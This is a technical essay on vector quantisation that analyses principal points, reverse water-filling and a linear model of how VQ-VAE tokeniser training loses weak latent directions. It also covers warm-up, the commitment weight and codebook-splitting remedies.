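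To picture the argument in two dimensions, suppose the codewords lay on a line that crossed an elliptical cloud of latents at an angle to its axes. Most of the latents in an outer cell would lie on the side of the line nearer the long axis, so their mean would fall off the line, and the next averaging step would move the codeword off it too.

This result does not determine which principal components the codewords use, since the two codewords on the short axis of the cloud also satisfy it. In a second theorem, Tarpey and colleagues prove Flury's conjecture that the principal points, which are the best K points, span the components with the largest variances.

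For Gaussian data, if a codebook varies along an axis of variance λ_a and ignores a stronger one of variance λ_b, swapping the two axes reduces the error. Every Gaussian coordinate has the same distribution when measured in standard deviations, so the same division into cells can be applied to the stronger axis instead. If the codebook leaves a fraction ε of the variance as error on an axis it uses, the swap changes the error on these two axes from ελ_a + λ_b to λ_a + ελ_b, a positive saving of (1 − ε)(λ_b − λ_a). Liberty, Padaki and Ingber (2026) use the same rescaling in *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* to prove that principal axes are the best coordinates for product quantisation, which cuts a vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook.

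Neither theorem gives the number of directions, q. The second also doesn't apply to a codebook that is self-consistent but not optimal, and gradient training and k-means guarantee at most self-consistency.

Neural latents need not be elliptically distributed either. Tarpey (1995), in *Principal Points and Self-Consistent Points of Symmetrical Multivariate Distributions*, extends part of the theory to distributions that stay the same when any principal coordinate changes sign. Curved data fall outside this class. Tarpey and Flury plot the principal components of shell measurements from 24 female turtles. The second component is positive at both ends of the first and mostly negative in the middle. Codewords at the cell means of such data would follow the curve rather than the first principal axis, so a codebook could vary in a direction merely because the data are curved.

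### Two codewords

Two codewords always lie on a line, and K codewords can span at most K − 1 dimensions once the mean is at the origin. The ideal channel has no such restriction, so the codebook and the channel can differ even in which directions they represent.

By the second theorem, the best two codewords for a Gaussian latent with variances 1 and 0.5 lie on the first axis, at ±0.798. They reduce the squared error along that axis from 1 to 0.363 but leave the error of 0.5 along the second axis unchanged, for a total of about 0.863. Splitting the distribution along the diagonal between the axes would leave a total error of 0.97.

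An ideal one-bit channel would represent both directions. The second becomes active at half a bit, so with one bit the water level is √0.5/2, or 0.354, and the total error is 0.707. The first direction receives three quarters of a bit and the second receives a quarter. A single choice between two codewords cannot provide three quarters of a bit about one coordinate and a quarter about another, independent one. A block code can come close, because with four bits for a block of four latents, it can use three on the four strong coordinates together and one on the four weak coordinates.

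Three codewords can span a plane, and when the variances are equal, the best three-codeword codebook does so. With both variances equal to 1, Tarpey and Flury's formula for points spaced evenly around a circle gives an error of 0.93 for three codewords. Placing all the codewords on one axis would give an error of at least 1, however many there are, because the other axis alone contributes 1.

### Four codewords

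With four codewords and unequal variances, a codebook can either represent one direction precisely or cover both directions coarsely. Let the variances be 1 and r, with r below 1. Placing all four points on the higher-variance axis leaves an error of 0.1175 + r. A two-by-two grid uses one bit on each axis and leaves an error of 0.3634(1 + r). The two errors are equal at r = 0.386, and below that ratio the line has the lower error. Reverse water-filling starts allocating bits to the second direction at a much lower ratio, r = 0.0625.

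The grid is not the best way to use both directions, however. Another candidate is a diamond, with two codewords on the strong axis at (±a, 0) and two on the weak axis at (0, ±b). For equal variances, Tarpey and Flury list the diamond as the best set of four points. In that case, it is the grid turned by 45 degrees and has the same error of 0.73.

For unequal variances, the diamond always has lower error than the grid. Suppose the equal-variance diamond and its cells are shrunk along the lower-variance axis to fit the new distribution. Each axis keeps the same fraction of its variance as error, 0.3634, so the total error equals the grid's. But the shrunken cells no longer assign every point to its nearest codeword, so Lloyd's algorithm can reduce the error further. Running it until the codewords settle gives the values in the table.

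| Weak variance r | Four on a line | Two-by-two grid | Diamond | Shannon limit, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.118 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.5 |
| 0.386 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.435 | 0.311 |
| 0.22 | 0.337 | 0.443 | 0.336 | 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.400 | 0.259 | 0.158 |

The diamond has lower squared error than the line once r exceeds about 0.22. As r falls, the diamond's two codewords on the weak axis move together near the origin, so the pattern approaches three codewords on a line and does worse than four. These figures do not rule out a better pattern, perhaps a slanted one. Tarpey (1998), in *Self-Consistent Patterns for Symmetric Multivariate Distributions*, compares several symmetric arrangements for the two-dimensional Gaussian. Any pattern that improves on the diamond above 0.22 must also leave the line, so the best four codewords use both directions from about that ratio at the latest.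 This is 3.5 times the ratio at which the ideal channel starts to use the second direction.

Lloyd's algorithm may not find the diamond even when the diamond has less error. If four codewords start slightly off the strong axis in a zigzag, one round of the algorithm multiplies the fastest-growing displacement by about 3.7r, so every small displacement shrinks when r is below 0.27. Between 0.22 and 0.27, a codebook that starts close to the line returns to it, although a two-dimensional codebook with less error exists. The algorithm can therefore lose a direction that the best codebook would keep, even without an encoder or straight-through gradient. However, this range of ratios is narrow, and the excess error within it is small.

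### How the number of directions grows with K

The best evidence for larger codebooks comes from mathematicians who study random functions. They treat a random path as one vector with infinitely many coordinates and look for the K paths that represent it best. This resembles a neural bottleneck, where a few thousand codewords have to cover far more dimensions than they can resolve. *Principal points and elliptical distributions* (2020) shows that the optimal points also lie in principal subspaces when the random functions are elliptically distributed.

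Luschgy, Pagès and Wilbertz (2008), in *Asymptotically optimal quantization schemes for Gaussian processes*, consider variances that eventually fall roughly as a power of the index, with the j-th proportional to 1/jᵇ for some b above 1. The optimal codebook spans the d strongest directions and has zeros in all the others. They prove that, for large K, d is at least about

$$\frac{1}{b^{1/(b-1)}}\cdot\frac{2\ln K}{b},$$

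and they conjecture that the growth is actually 2 ln K / b, without the factor in front. That would equal the leading-order number of active directions under reverse water-filling. *Functional quantization and metric entropy for Riemann-Liouville processes* also describes the conjecture as an open question. On either formula, the number of directions grows with the logarithm of the codebook size, so doubling a codebook always adds about the same small amount.

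Their main example is Brownian motion, the path of a particle that moves at random, over a unit of time. Its variances are 1/(π²(j − ½)²), so relative to the first they are 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on. Here b is 2, and the conjecture gives ln K directions, or about 0.7 of a direction for each doubling. Luschgy and colleagues computed codebooks numerically:

| Codewords | Directions | Error |
|---|---|---|
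| 1 | – | 0.5000 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1271 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0921 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.0475 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.0318 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.0238 |

For codebooks of up to 160 codewords, they compared dimensions and found that the best one changed at about 7, 20, 55 and 148 codewords, close to the powers of e. For larger codebooks they set the dimension by extending this pattern, so the 9 in the last row is based on the conjecture and is not a separate finding.

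Reverse water-filling activates the second to fifth directions of Brownian motion at rates that correspond to about 3, 8, 23 and 63 codewords. A finite codebook therefore needs two to three times as many entries to represent the next direction. This delay leaves it at most one direction behind the ideal channel, because each new direction requires nearly three times as many codewords as the last. At 10,000 codewords the ideal channel uses ten directions.

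The best codebook's error also moves closer to Shannon's limit as the codebook grows, from about 20% above it at 10 codewords to about 12% above it at 10,000. Luschgy and Pagès (2004), in *Sharp asymptotics of the functional quantization problem for Gaussian processes*, show that for processes of this kind, the ratio of the logarithm of the codebook size needed for a given error to the Shannon rate tends to 1 as that error shrinks. As the codebook covers more directions, coding a single vector begins to offer the advantages of coding a long block.

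Including the weakest of these directions reduces squared error only slightly. Luschgy and colleagues also built simpler codebooks that quantise each principal axis separately. With up to 10,000 codewords, the best of these uses 26 levels on the first axis, then 8, 4, 3, 2 and 2 on the next five, and does not represent the rest. It is self-consistent, spans six directions and leaves an error of 0.0264. The codebook with nine directions reduces this error by only a tenth, and part of that reduction comes from better-shaped cells.

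Brownian paths have effective dimension 21. At the rate of a codebook with 10,000 codewords, the ideal channel's output has ten active directions but an effective dimension of 5. Even an ideal quantiser can therefore greatly reduce the effective dimension when the variances have a long tail.

### High resolution and the range below it

The opposite regime is the one that most of classical quantisation theory describes. If the number of dimensions d stays fixed while K grows without limit, every direction eventually receives bits. Results due to Paul Zador and Allen Gersho then give the error of the best codebook per coordinate:

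$$z(d)\,(\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_d)^{1/d}\,K^{-2/d}.$$

Without the factor z(d), this is the water level when all directions are active. Quantising one vector at a time multiplies the error by z(d), which is about 2.72 for a single coordinate and falls towards 1 as d increases. In this regime the cells become small and have roughly the same proportions along every axis, so the error is the same in every direction, whatever the variances.

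The formula is accurate only when the cells are small compared with the spread of the data in every direction. For a single Gaussian variable and four codewords, it gives 0.17, while the true value is 0.1175. A bottleneck with 12 bits for 512 directions is far from meeting this condition unless its latents effectively occupy only a few dimensions.

Liberty and colleagues studied the range in between. They ran k-means with 256 codewords on Gaussian data with 4, 8, 16 or 32 coordinates and eight spectrum shapes, at several degrees of inequality between the variances. Each run trained on a million vectors and measured the error on 200,000 new ones. Shannon's formula gave errors that were 6% to 35% too low, and 18% too low on average across the unequal spectra. The shortfall was smaller in higher dimensions.

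They found that k-means departed from the high-resolution picture in two ways. It effectively ignored weak coordinates, leaving their full variance as error, as reverse water-filling would. Among the coordinates it did represent, the stronger ones had less error than the weaker ones, whereas Shannon's and Zador's formulas both give equal errors. The team also adjusted Zador's formula to fit data with equal variances, but the adjusted version still overestimated the error by up to 14% on the most unequal spectra.

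Their own model, the Extended Zador model, keeps the division of bits from reverse water-filling but discounts each coordinate's share. A coordinate that receives b bits keeps an error of

$$D_j = \lambda_j\,2^{-2\varphi(b)},$$

where φ(b), the effective rate, is never more than b. Liberty and colleagues fitted φ to k-means results for equal variances. With 256 codewords, all 8 bits on a single coordinate are worth 7.28. Spread over 32 equal coordinates, a quarter of a bit each is worth 0.19, and over 256 coordinates a thirty-second of a bit is worth 0.023. The model then chooses the bits b_j that minimise the total error, subject to a total of 8.

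On the unequal spectra, the model deviated from the measured error by 0.5% on average. The largest deviation, 2.3%, occurred in four dimensions. Liberty and colleagues suspect that the deviation arises because a codebook cannot have a fractional number of levels along an axis. The four-codeword example, in which the best pattern jumps from a line to a diamond, is an extreme case of this effect.

In this model, as in reverse water-filling, a direction receives bits only if its variance exceeds a threshold, but the threshold is higher because the first fraction of a bit is worth least. If one strong direction has all 256 codewords, a second needs about 0.000055 times the first's variance to receive bits, compared with 0.000015 times for the ideal channel. The ratio between these thresholds is 3.6, nearly the same as for four codewords, although two-dimensional data lie outside the range that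 Liberty and colleagues tested. The ratio shrinks as more directions are used. When four equal directions share the 256 codewords, a fifth needs 1.9 times the variance that Shannon's formula requires, and with 32 equal directions, the next needs 1.2 times what the formula requires.

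## A solvable model of how training loses weak directions

For a fixed set of latents, the best codebook ignores a weak direction only when using the bits elsewhere would reduce more error. In a tokeniser, however, the encoder sets the latents' variances, and it is still learning while the codebook adapts to it. To model this, Zhao and colleagues replace the codebook with the ideal channel of rate R = log₂ K and recompute that channel at every instant of training. In this model, which they call RD-AE, the quantiser is always optimal for the current latents, yet training still loses directions that R bits could have covered.

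### Learning without a quantiser

Suppose the data have independent Gaussian directions with variances σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ …, and that the encoder and decoder are linear. In the simplest case the encoder multiplies direction j by a weight u_j and the decoder multiplies it by v_j. Without a quantiser, the output in direction j is u_j v_j x_j and the average squared error is

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(1-u_jv_j)^2 .$$

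In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot u_j = 2\sigma_j^2 v_j(1-u_jv_j),\qquad \dot v_j = 2\sigma_j^2 u_j(1-u_jv_j),$$

where a dot means the rate of change over training time. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning is slow while both are small. If they start equal, they stay equal. Their product r_j = u_j v_j is the fraction of direction j that the network has learned, and it obeys

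$$\dot r_j = 4\sigma_j^2 r_j(1-r_j),\qquad r_j(t) = \Big(1+\tfrac{1-s}{s}\,e^{-4\sigma_j^2 t}\Big)^{-1},$$

where s is the learned fraction at the start. This is a logistic curve: a long wait, a fast rise and a levelling off at 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the learning curves of linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), and Zhao and colleagues build on their result.

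A direction is half learned at time ln((1 − s)/s)/(4σ_j²), so a direction with a quarter of the variance takes four times as long. In the running example, where the variances are 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, directions that start at s = 0.01 are half learned at times of about 0.07, 0.29, 1.15 and 4.6.

The delay temporarily exaggerates the differences in variance between latent directions. The latent variance in direction j is λ_j = u_j²σ_j², which equals r_jσ_j² when the weights are balanced (u_j = v_j). At the start, every λ_j is the same small multiple of the data's variance in that direction. At t = 0.2, component 1 is fully learned and component 4 has barely changed, so their latent variances differ by a factor of about 5,250, compared with 64 in the data. By the end of training, the factor is 64 again. In an unquantised autoencoder, the effective dimension of the latents therefore falls and then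 recovers as the weaker directions are learned.

The assumption of equal starting weights is harmless if the weights are small. The gap between u_j and v_j shrinks during training, so weights that start at 0.1 and 0.05 end within 0.004 of each other. Zhao and colleagues remark that the gap decays to zero, which is not quite right, because the flow conserves u_j² − v_j². *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper, 2018) uses the same conserved quantity to solve its equations.

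Sequential learning also doesn't require the encoder to start out aligned with the data. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) treats general initial weight matrices with entries of small size ρ. The singular vectors settle first, and the network then learns the singular values one at a time. The loss stays on a plateau for a time of order log(1/ρ) before each quick drop. In simulations of a six-layer linear network in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch, keeps these stages but lengthens them.

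Refinetti and Goldt (2022) found evidence of this in non-linear autoencoders too. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, they trained a network with three sigmoidal hidden neurons on 1,000-dimensional data that had three strong directions. The error fell in sudden steps, and the plateaus between them matched the error of principal component analysis with one, two and then three components. The visibility of the plateaus depends on how far apart the leading eigenvalues are.

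This order does not always hold, though. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes a balanced start from which the directions are not learned in sequence, even though they evolve separately. Under the logistic formula, for example, a weak direction can finish first if it starts far enough ahead.

### Adding the ideal channel

RD-AE puts the optimal Gaussian channel, with its gain c_j and added noise, between encoder and decoder. With θ for the water level, c_j is 1 − θ/λ_j in an active direction and zero in an inactive one. Three averages are needed to obtain the training equations:

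$$\mathbb{E}[z_{q,j}^2]=\mathbb{E}[z_jz_{q,j}]=c_ju_j^2\sigma_j^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[x_jz_{q,j}]=c_ju_j\sigma_j^2 .$$

During the backward pass, the model holds the channel fixed, much as a VQ-VAE holds its codewords fixed while it updates the encoder.

The decoder follows the ordinary gradient. Differentiating the squared error E(x_j − v_j z_{q,j})² with respect to v_j and changing the sign gives

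$$\dot v_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}[x_jz_{q,j}]-2v_j\,\mathbb{E}[z_{q,j}^2] = 2\sigma_j^2\,c_ju_j(1-u_jv_j).$$

For the encoder, the straight-through estimator treats a change in z_j as an equal change in z_{q,j}, so the output changes by v_j x_j per unit of u_j. The resulting push on the encoder weight is

$$2v_j\,\mathbb{E}[(x_j-v_jz_{q,j})\,x_j] = 2\sigma_j^2v_j(1-c_ju_jv_j).$$

The commitment loss pulls the other way, by 2β E[(z_j − z_{q,j})x_j], which equals 2βσ_j²(1 − c_j)u_j. Together these give

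$$\dot u_j = 2\sigma_j^2v_j(1-c_ju_jv_j)-2\beta\sigma_j^2(1-c_j)u_j .$$

Zhao and colleagues write the last term as 2βD_j/u_j, where D_j is the channel's squared error in direction j. The two forms are equal.

With β = 1 and u_j = v_j, both equations reduce to the same expression, so the weights stay equal. The learned fraction then obeys

$$\dot r_j = 4\sigma_j^2\,c_j\,r_j(1-r_j).$$

This is the plain autoencoder's equation slowed by the factor c_j. As K grows without limit, every gain approaches 1 and the equation reduces to the plain one, but getting close would require an impractically large codebook. In the running example with 10 bits, the gains at the start are 0.996, 0.984, 0.94 and 0.75, so the channel hardly affects the strong components and slows the weakest by a quarter. The change in the water level eventually stops component 4.

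### How the water level overtakes a weak direction

Each λ_j starts at the same multiple s of the data's variance in direction j, and reverse water-filling depends only on ratios of variances. The directions active at the start are therefore exactly those an ideal code for the data would use. Training can only remove directions from this set.

While k directions are active, the water level is the geometric mean of their variances times 2^(−2R/k). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

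$$\frac{\dot\theta}{\theta} = \frac1k\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\frac{\dot\lambda_i}{\lambda_i},\qquad \frac{\dot\lambda_i}{\lambda_i}=4\sigma_i^2c_i(1-r_i).$$

The water level's relative growth rate is thus the average of the active directions' relative growth rates. Early in training, the weakest active direction grows more slowly than average because both its variance and its gain are the smallest, so the water level catches up with it. As its variance approaches the water level, its gain falls towards zero and its growth slows further. It has the best chance of staying active if the strong directions level off before the water level reaches it. They then add nothing to the average, so the weak direction can grow faster than the water level.

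With 10 bits in the running example, component 4's variance starts at four times the water level. Its relative growth rate is about 0.7 per unit of time, while the water level's is about 21. Component 1 accounts for about three quarters of the water level's growth rate. At about t = 0.08, the water level rises above component 4's variance, which has barely grown.

From then on c₄ = 0 and the equations for that direction become

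$$\dot v_j=0,\qquad \dot u_j = 2\sigma_j^2(v_j-\beta u_j).$$

The decoder receives a constant zero in this coordinate, so its gradient is zero. In the encoder, the straight-through gradient pushes the weight u_j up by 2σ_j²v_j and the commitment loss pulls it down by 2σ_j²βu_j. At β = 1 with balanced weights (u_j = v_j), these terms cancel. The direction stops changing while the water level stays constant or rises, so the direction never returns. If the weights are slightly unequal, u_j moves until it equals v_j and then stops.

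An inactive direction would stay frozen even with the exact derivative of the reconstruction loss, because a small change in its encoder weight has no effect on the output. The straight-through estimator's gradient is known to be wrong, but it is the only term that acts to increase that weight, and the commitment loss cancels it.

Noise alone does not cause permanent loss of this kind. Pretorius and colleagues studied linear denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct inputs from noisy copies of them. If a direction has variance λ and the noise has variance ε, the network ends up passing on the fraction

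$$w^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\varepsilon}.$$

A direction with ten times the noise variance keeps 91% of its size, while one with a tenth of the noise variance keeps 9%. Weak directions therefore shrink, but each settles at its own non-zero value, independently of the others. In RD-AE, by contrast, a direction can receive exactly nothing, depending on how the other directions grow.

### The cost of a cold start

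Starting with the quantiser switched on from the first step is called a cold start. How many bits a direction needs to survive one can be bounded using the equations above, although Zhao and colleagues do not state this bound. The channel slows weak directions more than strong ones. So when direction m has reached any given learned fraction, the stronger directions are at least as far ahead as they would be in a plain autoencoder. To survive, direction m must stay above the water throughout, which requires

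$$R > \max_t\ \tfrac12\sum_{i<m}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2\,g_i(t)}{\sigma_m^2\,g_m(t)},$$

where g_i(t) is the logistic curve of the plain autoencoder. This is the usual threshold for an active direction, evaluated at the worst moment of training. For the running example and a start at s = 0.01, it gives:

| Component | Variance | Half learned at | Bits needed, ideal code | Bits needed, cold start |
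|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 1 | at least 3.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 3 | at least 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 6 | at least 13.1 |

An ideal channel starts to use component 4 above 64 codewords, but training from a cold start requires about 8,800 or more. Smaller starting weights raise this threshold because they lengthen the delay between learning one direction and the next. For component 2, every tenfold reduction in s adds about 1.2 bits.

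When training ends, each surviving direction has r_j = 1, and its latent variance equals its data variance. An active direction then contributes θ to the reconstruction error and an inactive one contributes its whole variance. With k survivors, the loss levels off at

$$L_\infty = k\,\theta_k+\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2,\qquad \theta_k=(\sigma_1^2\cdots\sigma_k^2)^{1/k}\,2^{-2R/k}.$$

In the running example with 1,024 codewords, a cold start keeps at most three components, so the loss is at least 0.37, compared with an ideal loss of 0.25.

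The ideal is a valid comparison even though the channel minimises error in the latents and the loss measures error in the data. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the decoder builds its output from z_q alone, so the output carries at most R bits about the input. No encoder and decoder can therefore achieve lower distortion than the data's distortion-rate function gives at R bits.

### The simulation with 64 directions

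Real encoders mix their coordinates, so Zhao and colleagues also simulated the model with full weight matrices W₁ and W₂. The equations are

$$\dot W_1 = 2\,(W_2^\top - W_2^\top W_2MW_1)\,\Sigma-2\beta\,(I-M)W_1\Sigma,\qquad \dot W_2 = 2\,\Sigma W_1^\top M-2\,W_2\Gamma,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data and Γ is that of the channel's output. The main text of their paper calls M a covariance of the channel's noise, but the appendix defines it as the matrix of gains, so that the average output for a latent z is Mz. Only the second reading fits the equations: with unlimited bits, M approaches the identity matrix, whereas a noise covariance would approach zero.

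The data had 64 directions, the j-th with variance 1/j. The team used β = 1 and drew every entry of both matrices independently from a narrow Gaussian, so the encoder and decoder did not start balanced or aligned with the data. They repeated each run with 128 random seeds and found almost no variation between them. Without a quantiser, the loss went to zero, and the effective dimension of the latents dipped and then recovered. With the channel, it dipped and stayed low, at 3 with 10 bits, 4 with 14 bits and 5 with 18 bits.

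For comparison, the threshold formula gives the number of directions an ideal code would use on the same spectrum. That number includes every direction that receives any bits, while effective dimension counts only the directions needed to reach 99% of the variance, so the table also gives the effective dimension of the ideal code's output. The last two columns come from the distortion-rate function and the plateau formula, with k set to the simulated dimension.

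| Bits | Active directions, ideal | Effective dimension of ideal output | Effective dimension of latents, simulated | Lowest possible loss | Loss by plateau formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 2.35 | 2.93 |
| 14 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 2.06 | 2.67 |
| 18 | 27 | 21 | 5 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

By either count, training loses most of the directions that the bits could have encoded. If the latents had kept the full spectrum of the data, their effective dimension would have been 62 at all three rates.

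At 10 bits, an ideal code also gives no bits to directions 17 to 64, which have a combined variance of 1.36, so discarding them is optimal. Training also discards directions 4 to 16, which have a combined variance of 1.55, although an ideal code would give them bits. Recovering them would reduce the loss by only 0.57, because 10 bits cannot describe them precisely.

The plateau formula also explains why enlarging the codebook after directions have been lost barely reduces the loss. With three surviving directions and 10 bits, the lost directions account for 2.91 of the total loss of 2.93. Even unlimited extra bits for the same three directions would remove only the remaining 0.016. In the simulation the loss falls as R increases, but mainly because a higher rate lets one more direction survive.

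The cold-start bound is one above the simulated dimension at 10, 14 and 18 bits. It allows at most four, five and six directions to survive, respectively, if the weights are diagonal and start at 0.01, roughly the largest singular value of the random matrices in the simulation. The match is approximate because random matrices also have many smaller singular values, but it suggests that the diagonal equations capture the main reason for the collapse.

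### The warm-up theorem

If the problem is that quantisation begins while the latent variances are too unequal, it may help to train without the quantiser until the weak directions catch up. Zhao and colleagues call this autoencoder warm-up and analyse it for balanced diagonal weights with β = 1. After a warm-up of length T, the latent variance in direction j is g_j(T)σ_j². Let m be the largest number for which

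$$R > \tfrac12\sum_{i<m}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2\,g_i(T)}{\sigma_m^2\,g_m(T)} .$$

Their theorem states that at most m directions are active at the end of training, and that the final loss is at least mθ_m plus the total variance of the directions after the mth.

The proof follows from the mechanism described above. When the quantiser is switched on, the latent variances are in the same order as the data variances because stronger directions have learned faster. Reverse water-filling therefore activates only the first m directions. The inactive directions stay frozen because their weights are balanced, and they can't return because the water level never falls. Some active directions may drop out later, so m is only an upper limit on how many survive. The survivors end with their full data variances, and the loss is that of an ideal code restricted to them. An ideal code that could use all m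 directions would do at least as well, which gives the bound on the loss.

The running example with 10 bits shows why a short warm-up may be useless. For component 4 to be above the water level when the quantiser is switched on, the warm-up must be either shorter than about 0.08 or longer than about 2.9. With the shorter warm-up, component 4 starts out active, but the water level soon rises above it. With the longer one, the other three components have finished growing, so component 4 can grow past the water level. It is only 16% learned by then, so the warm-up need not last until every direction is fully learned.

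With no warm-up, every g_j equals s and the theorem allows as many directions as the ideal code uses, so it cannot prove that a cold start leads to collapse. The evidence for that comes from the water-level equation and the simulations. Zhao and colleagues checked the theorem with diagonal weights starting at 0.1, the 1/j spectrum and rates of 12, 14 and 16 bits. For short warm-ups, the observed collapse was severe and the bound was uninformative. As the warm-up grew longer, the bound tightened, and both the number of surviving directions and the loss approached their ideal values.

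The calculation needs only the spectrum of the latents at the end of the warm-up. Zhao and colleagues also apply it to trained VQGAN models. The theorem's assumptions do not hold for these models, so the result there is an empirical guide.

### How much depends on the commitment weight

Permanent freezing relies on an exact cancellation at β = 1, whereas VQ-VAEs commonly use 0.25. Zhao and colleagues chose β = 1 because it keeps the encoder and decoder balanced, and they rely on experiments with real tokenisers to justify applying the predictions at other values. Their own equation shows what changes in the model. In an inactive direction the decoder weight is constant, so the encoder weight follows

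$$u_j(t) = \frac{v_j}{\beta}+\Big(u_j(0)-\frac{v_j}{\beta}\Big)e^{-2\beta\sigma_j^2t},$$

with time measured from the moment when the direction became inactive. For β between 0 and 1, the encoder weight grows until it equals the decoder weight divided by β. At β = 0.25 it can grow fourfold from balance, and the latent variance sixteenfold. If that lifts the variance above the water level, the direction becomes active again, the decoder weight starts to grow, and learning resumes.

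The water level is also higher when β is smaller. A surviving direction settles where u_jv_j = 1 and v_j = βu_j, which gives an encoder weight of 1/√β. At β = 0.25 the survivors therefore end with four times the latent variance they would have at β = 1, and this raises the water level fourfold. An inactive direction thus gains a factor of four on the water, not sixteen. With k survivors, it is certain to recover if

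$$v_j^2\sigma_j^2 > \beta\,\theta_k .$$

If components 1 to 3 survive in the running example at 10 bits, component 4 is sure to recover if its decoder weight had reached 0.2 by the time it became inactive. In the cold start at β = 1, the water level overtakes component 4 when its weight is about 0.1. A start with β = 0.25 would follow a slightly different path, but the comparison suggests that a direction cut off early may stay inactive, while one whose weight had grown larger may return. The model therefore guarantees neither permanent freezing nor recovery at the usual setting.

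At β = 0 the commitment loss disappears, and every inactive direction with a positive decoder weight eventually recovers. Its encoder weight grows at the constant rate 2σ_j²v_j, so its latent variance grows with the square of time. The active directions also keep growing, because nothing fixes the scale of the latents, but in the long run their variances grow only in proportion to time, so the inactive direction's variance eventually exceeds the water level. An ideal channel can follow latents that grow forever, but a codebook that updates gradually may fall behind, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why removing the commitment loss works less well in VQGAN than in the model.

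The equations also differ from ordinary training in that they are not the gradient of any loss function. If they were, v_j would affect the speed of u_j exactly as much as u_j affects the speed of v_j. With the channel held fixed, the two effects differ by 2σ_j²(1 − c_j), which is zero only when the channel is perfect. The loss is therefore not guaranteed to fall at every step, and training is not guaranteed to stop at a minimum of any function. This causes no trouble in the diagonal case with β = 1, because the learned fractions never decrease.

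### Would another optimiser avoid the collapse?

In RD-AE the water level overtakes weak directions because strong ones grow first. An optimiser that trained all directions at the same speed might therefore prevent the collapse without warm-up. Muon, an optimiser that gives the singular directions of a gradient about equal weight, comes close to this. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version in deep linear networks, where all singular values grow together and the smaller ones finish first. If encoder weights also grew together, the latent variances would keep the same ratios as the data variances, and the active set would remain the ideal one.

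Small batches could undo this advantage. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that Muon learns directions in parallel when it uses the full data set at each step, but that noise from small batches makes it learn them one after another again, larger features first. Zhao and colleagues trained their VQGAN models with Adam. Training the same tokeniser from a cold start with Muon at several batch sizes, with the codebook and commitment loss unchanged, would test whether the order of learning causes the collapse.

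## How many dimensions trained codebooks use, and attempts to raise the number

Where researchers have counted the dimensions a trained codebook uses, they have usually found ten or fewer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues give four to ten as the typical range for VQ-VAEs. Zhao and colleagues cite the same study for a range of two to five in VQGAN models with 1,024 to 16,384 codewords, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Zhao's team also trained VQGAN on 20,000 ImageNet images and found an effective dimension of 2 with 1,024, 16,384 and 65,536 codewords. Starting the codewords from k-means and moving dead ones raised the count only to 3, 3 and 5. When Zhao's team enlarged WavTokenizer's codebook from 4,096 to 16,384 codewords, the count stayed at 4.

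An ideal code would usually add directions as the codebook grows. If the jth latent direction has variance 1/j, the code uses 16 directions at 10 bits and 24 at 16 bits. The number grows more slowly when the variances fall more steeply. If each variance is a sixteenth of the one before, the code uses three directions at 10 bits and four at 16 bits, which is close to VQGAN's counts. A small, nearly constant number of dimensions may therefore be a sound use of few bits, or it may mean that training has lost directions the bits could have covered. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the number of dimensions and comparing the reconstructions.

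### Forcing the latents to spread out

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried to raise the number of dimensions used with rank regularisation, which penalises representations that occupy too few dimensions during training. They report that enforcing higher dimension "could lead to degraded performance", and they describe VQ-VAEs as naturally reaching a low-dimensional regime.

A calculation with the ideal channel shows why such a penalty can do harm. As in the simulation of the previous section, the source has 64 independent Gaussian directions with variances 1/j, and the channel carries 10 bits. The encoder can rescale each direction freely, and the decoder reverses the rescaling exactly. If the encoder makes all 64 latent variances equal, the channel gives each direction about 0.16 bits, which leaves 2^(−20/64), or 81%, of each direction's variance as error.

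| Latent variances | Reconstruction error at 10 bits |
|---|---|
| Same as the data | 2.35 |
| Equal in the strongest 8 directions, zero elsewhere | 2.51 |
| Three directions survive a cold start | 2.93 |
| Equal in all 64 directions | 3.82 |

Giving all 64 directions equal variance produces more error than keeping only three. When variances are unequal, the quantiser spends its few bits on the directions that matter most for the output, and a strong rank penalty removes this effect by evening out the variances. But eight directions with equal variance come within 7% of the ideal error, clearly better than three. The failure of a rank penalty is therefore weak evidence that a handful of dimensions is best, because a gentler penalty, or one that stopped at eight dimensions, might have helped.

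### Splitting the latent into parts

Zhang, Shen and colleagues propose a different remedy, Divide-and-Conquer VQ (DCVQ), which splits the latent space into several low-dimensional subspaces and quantises each one independently. Each subspace can then stay within the range of dimensions that VQ-VAEs seem to settle into, while the subspaces together span more dimensions. The researchers report better reconstructions across image datasets.

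DCVQ is a form of product quantisation, and its gains are evidence about dimension only if the split and unsplit models use the same total number of bits. Four parts with 1,024 codewords each use 40 bits per latent, while a single codebook of that size uses 10. In the 64-direction example, the 30 extra bits alone would increase an ideal code's active directions from 16 to 58 and reduce its error from 2.35 to 1.09. If the total were held at 10 bits, each of the four parts would have fewer than six codewords on average.

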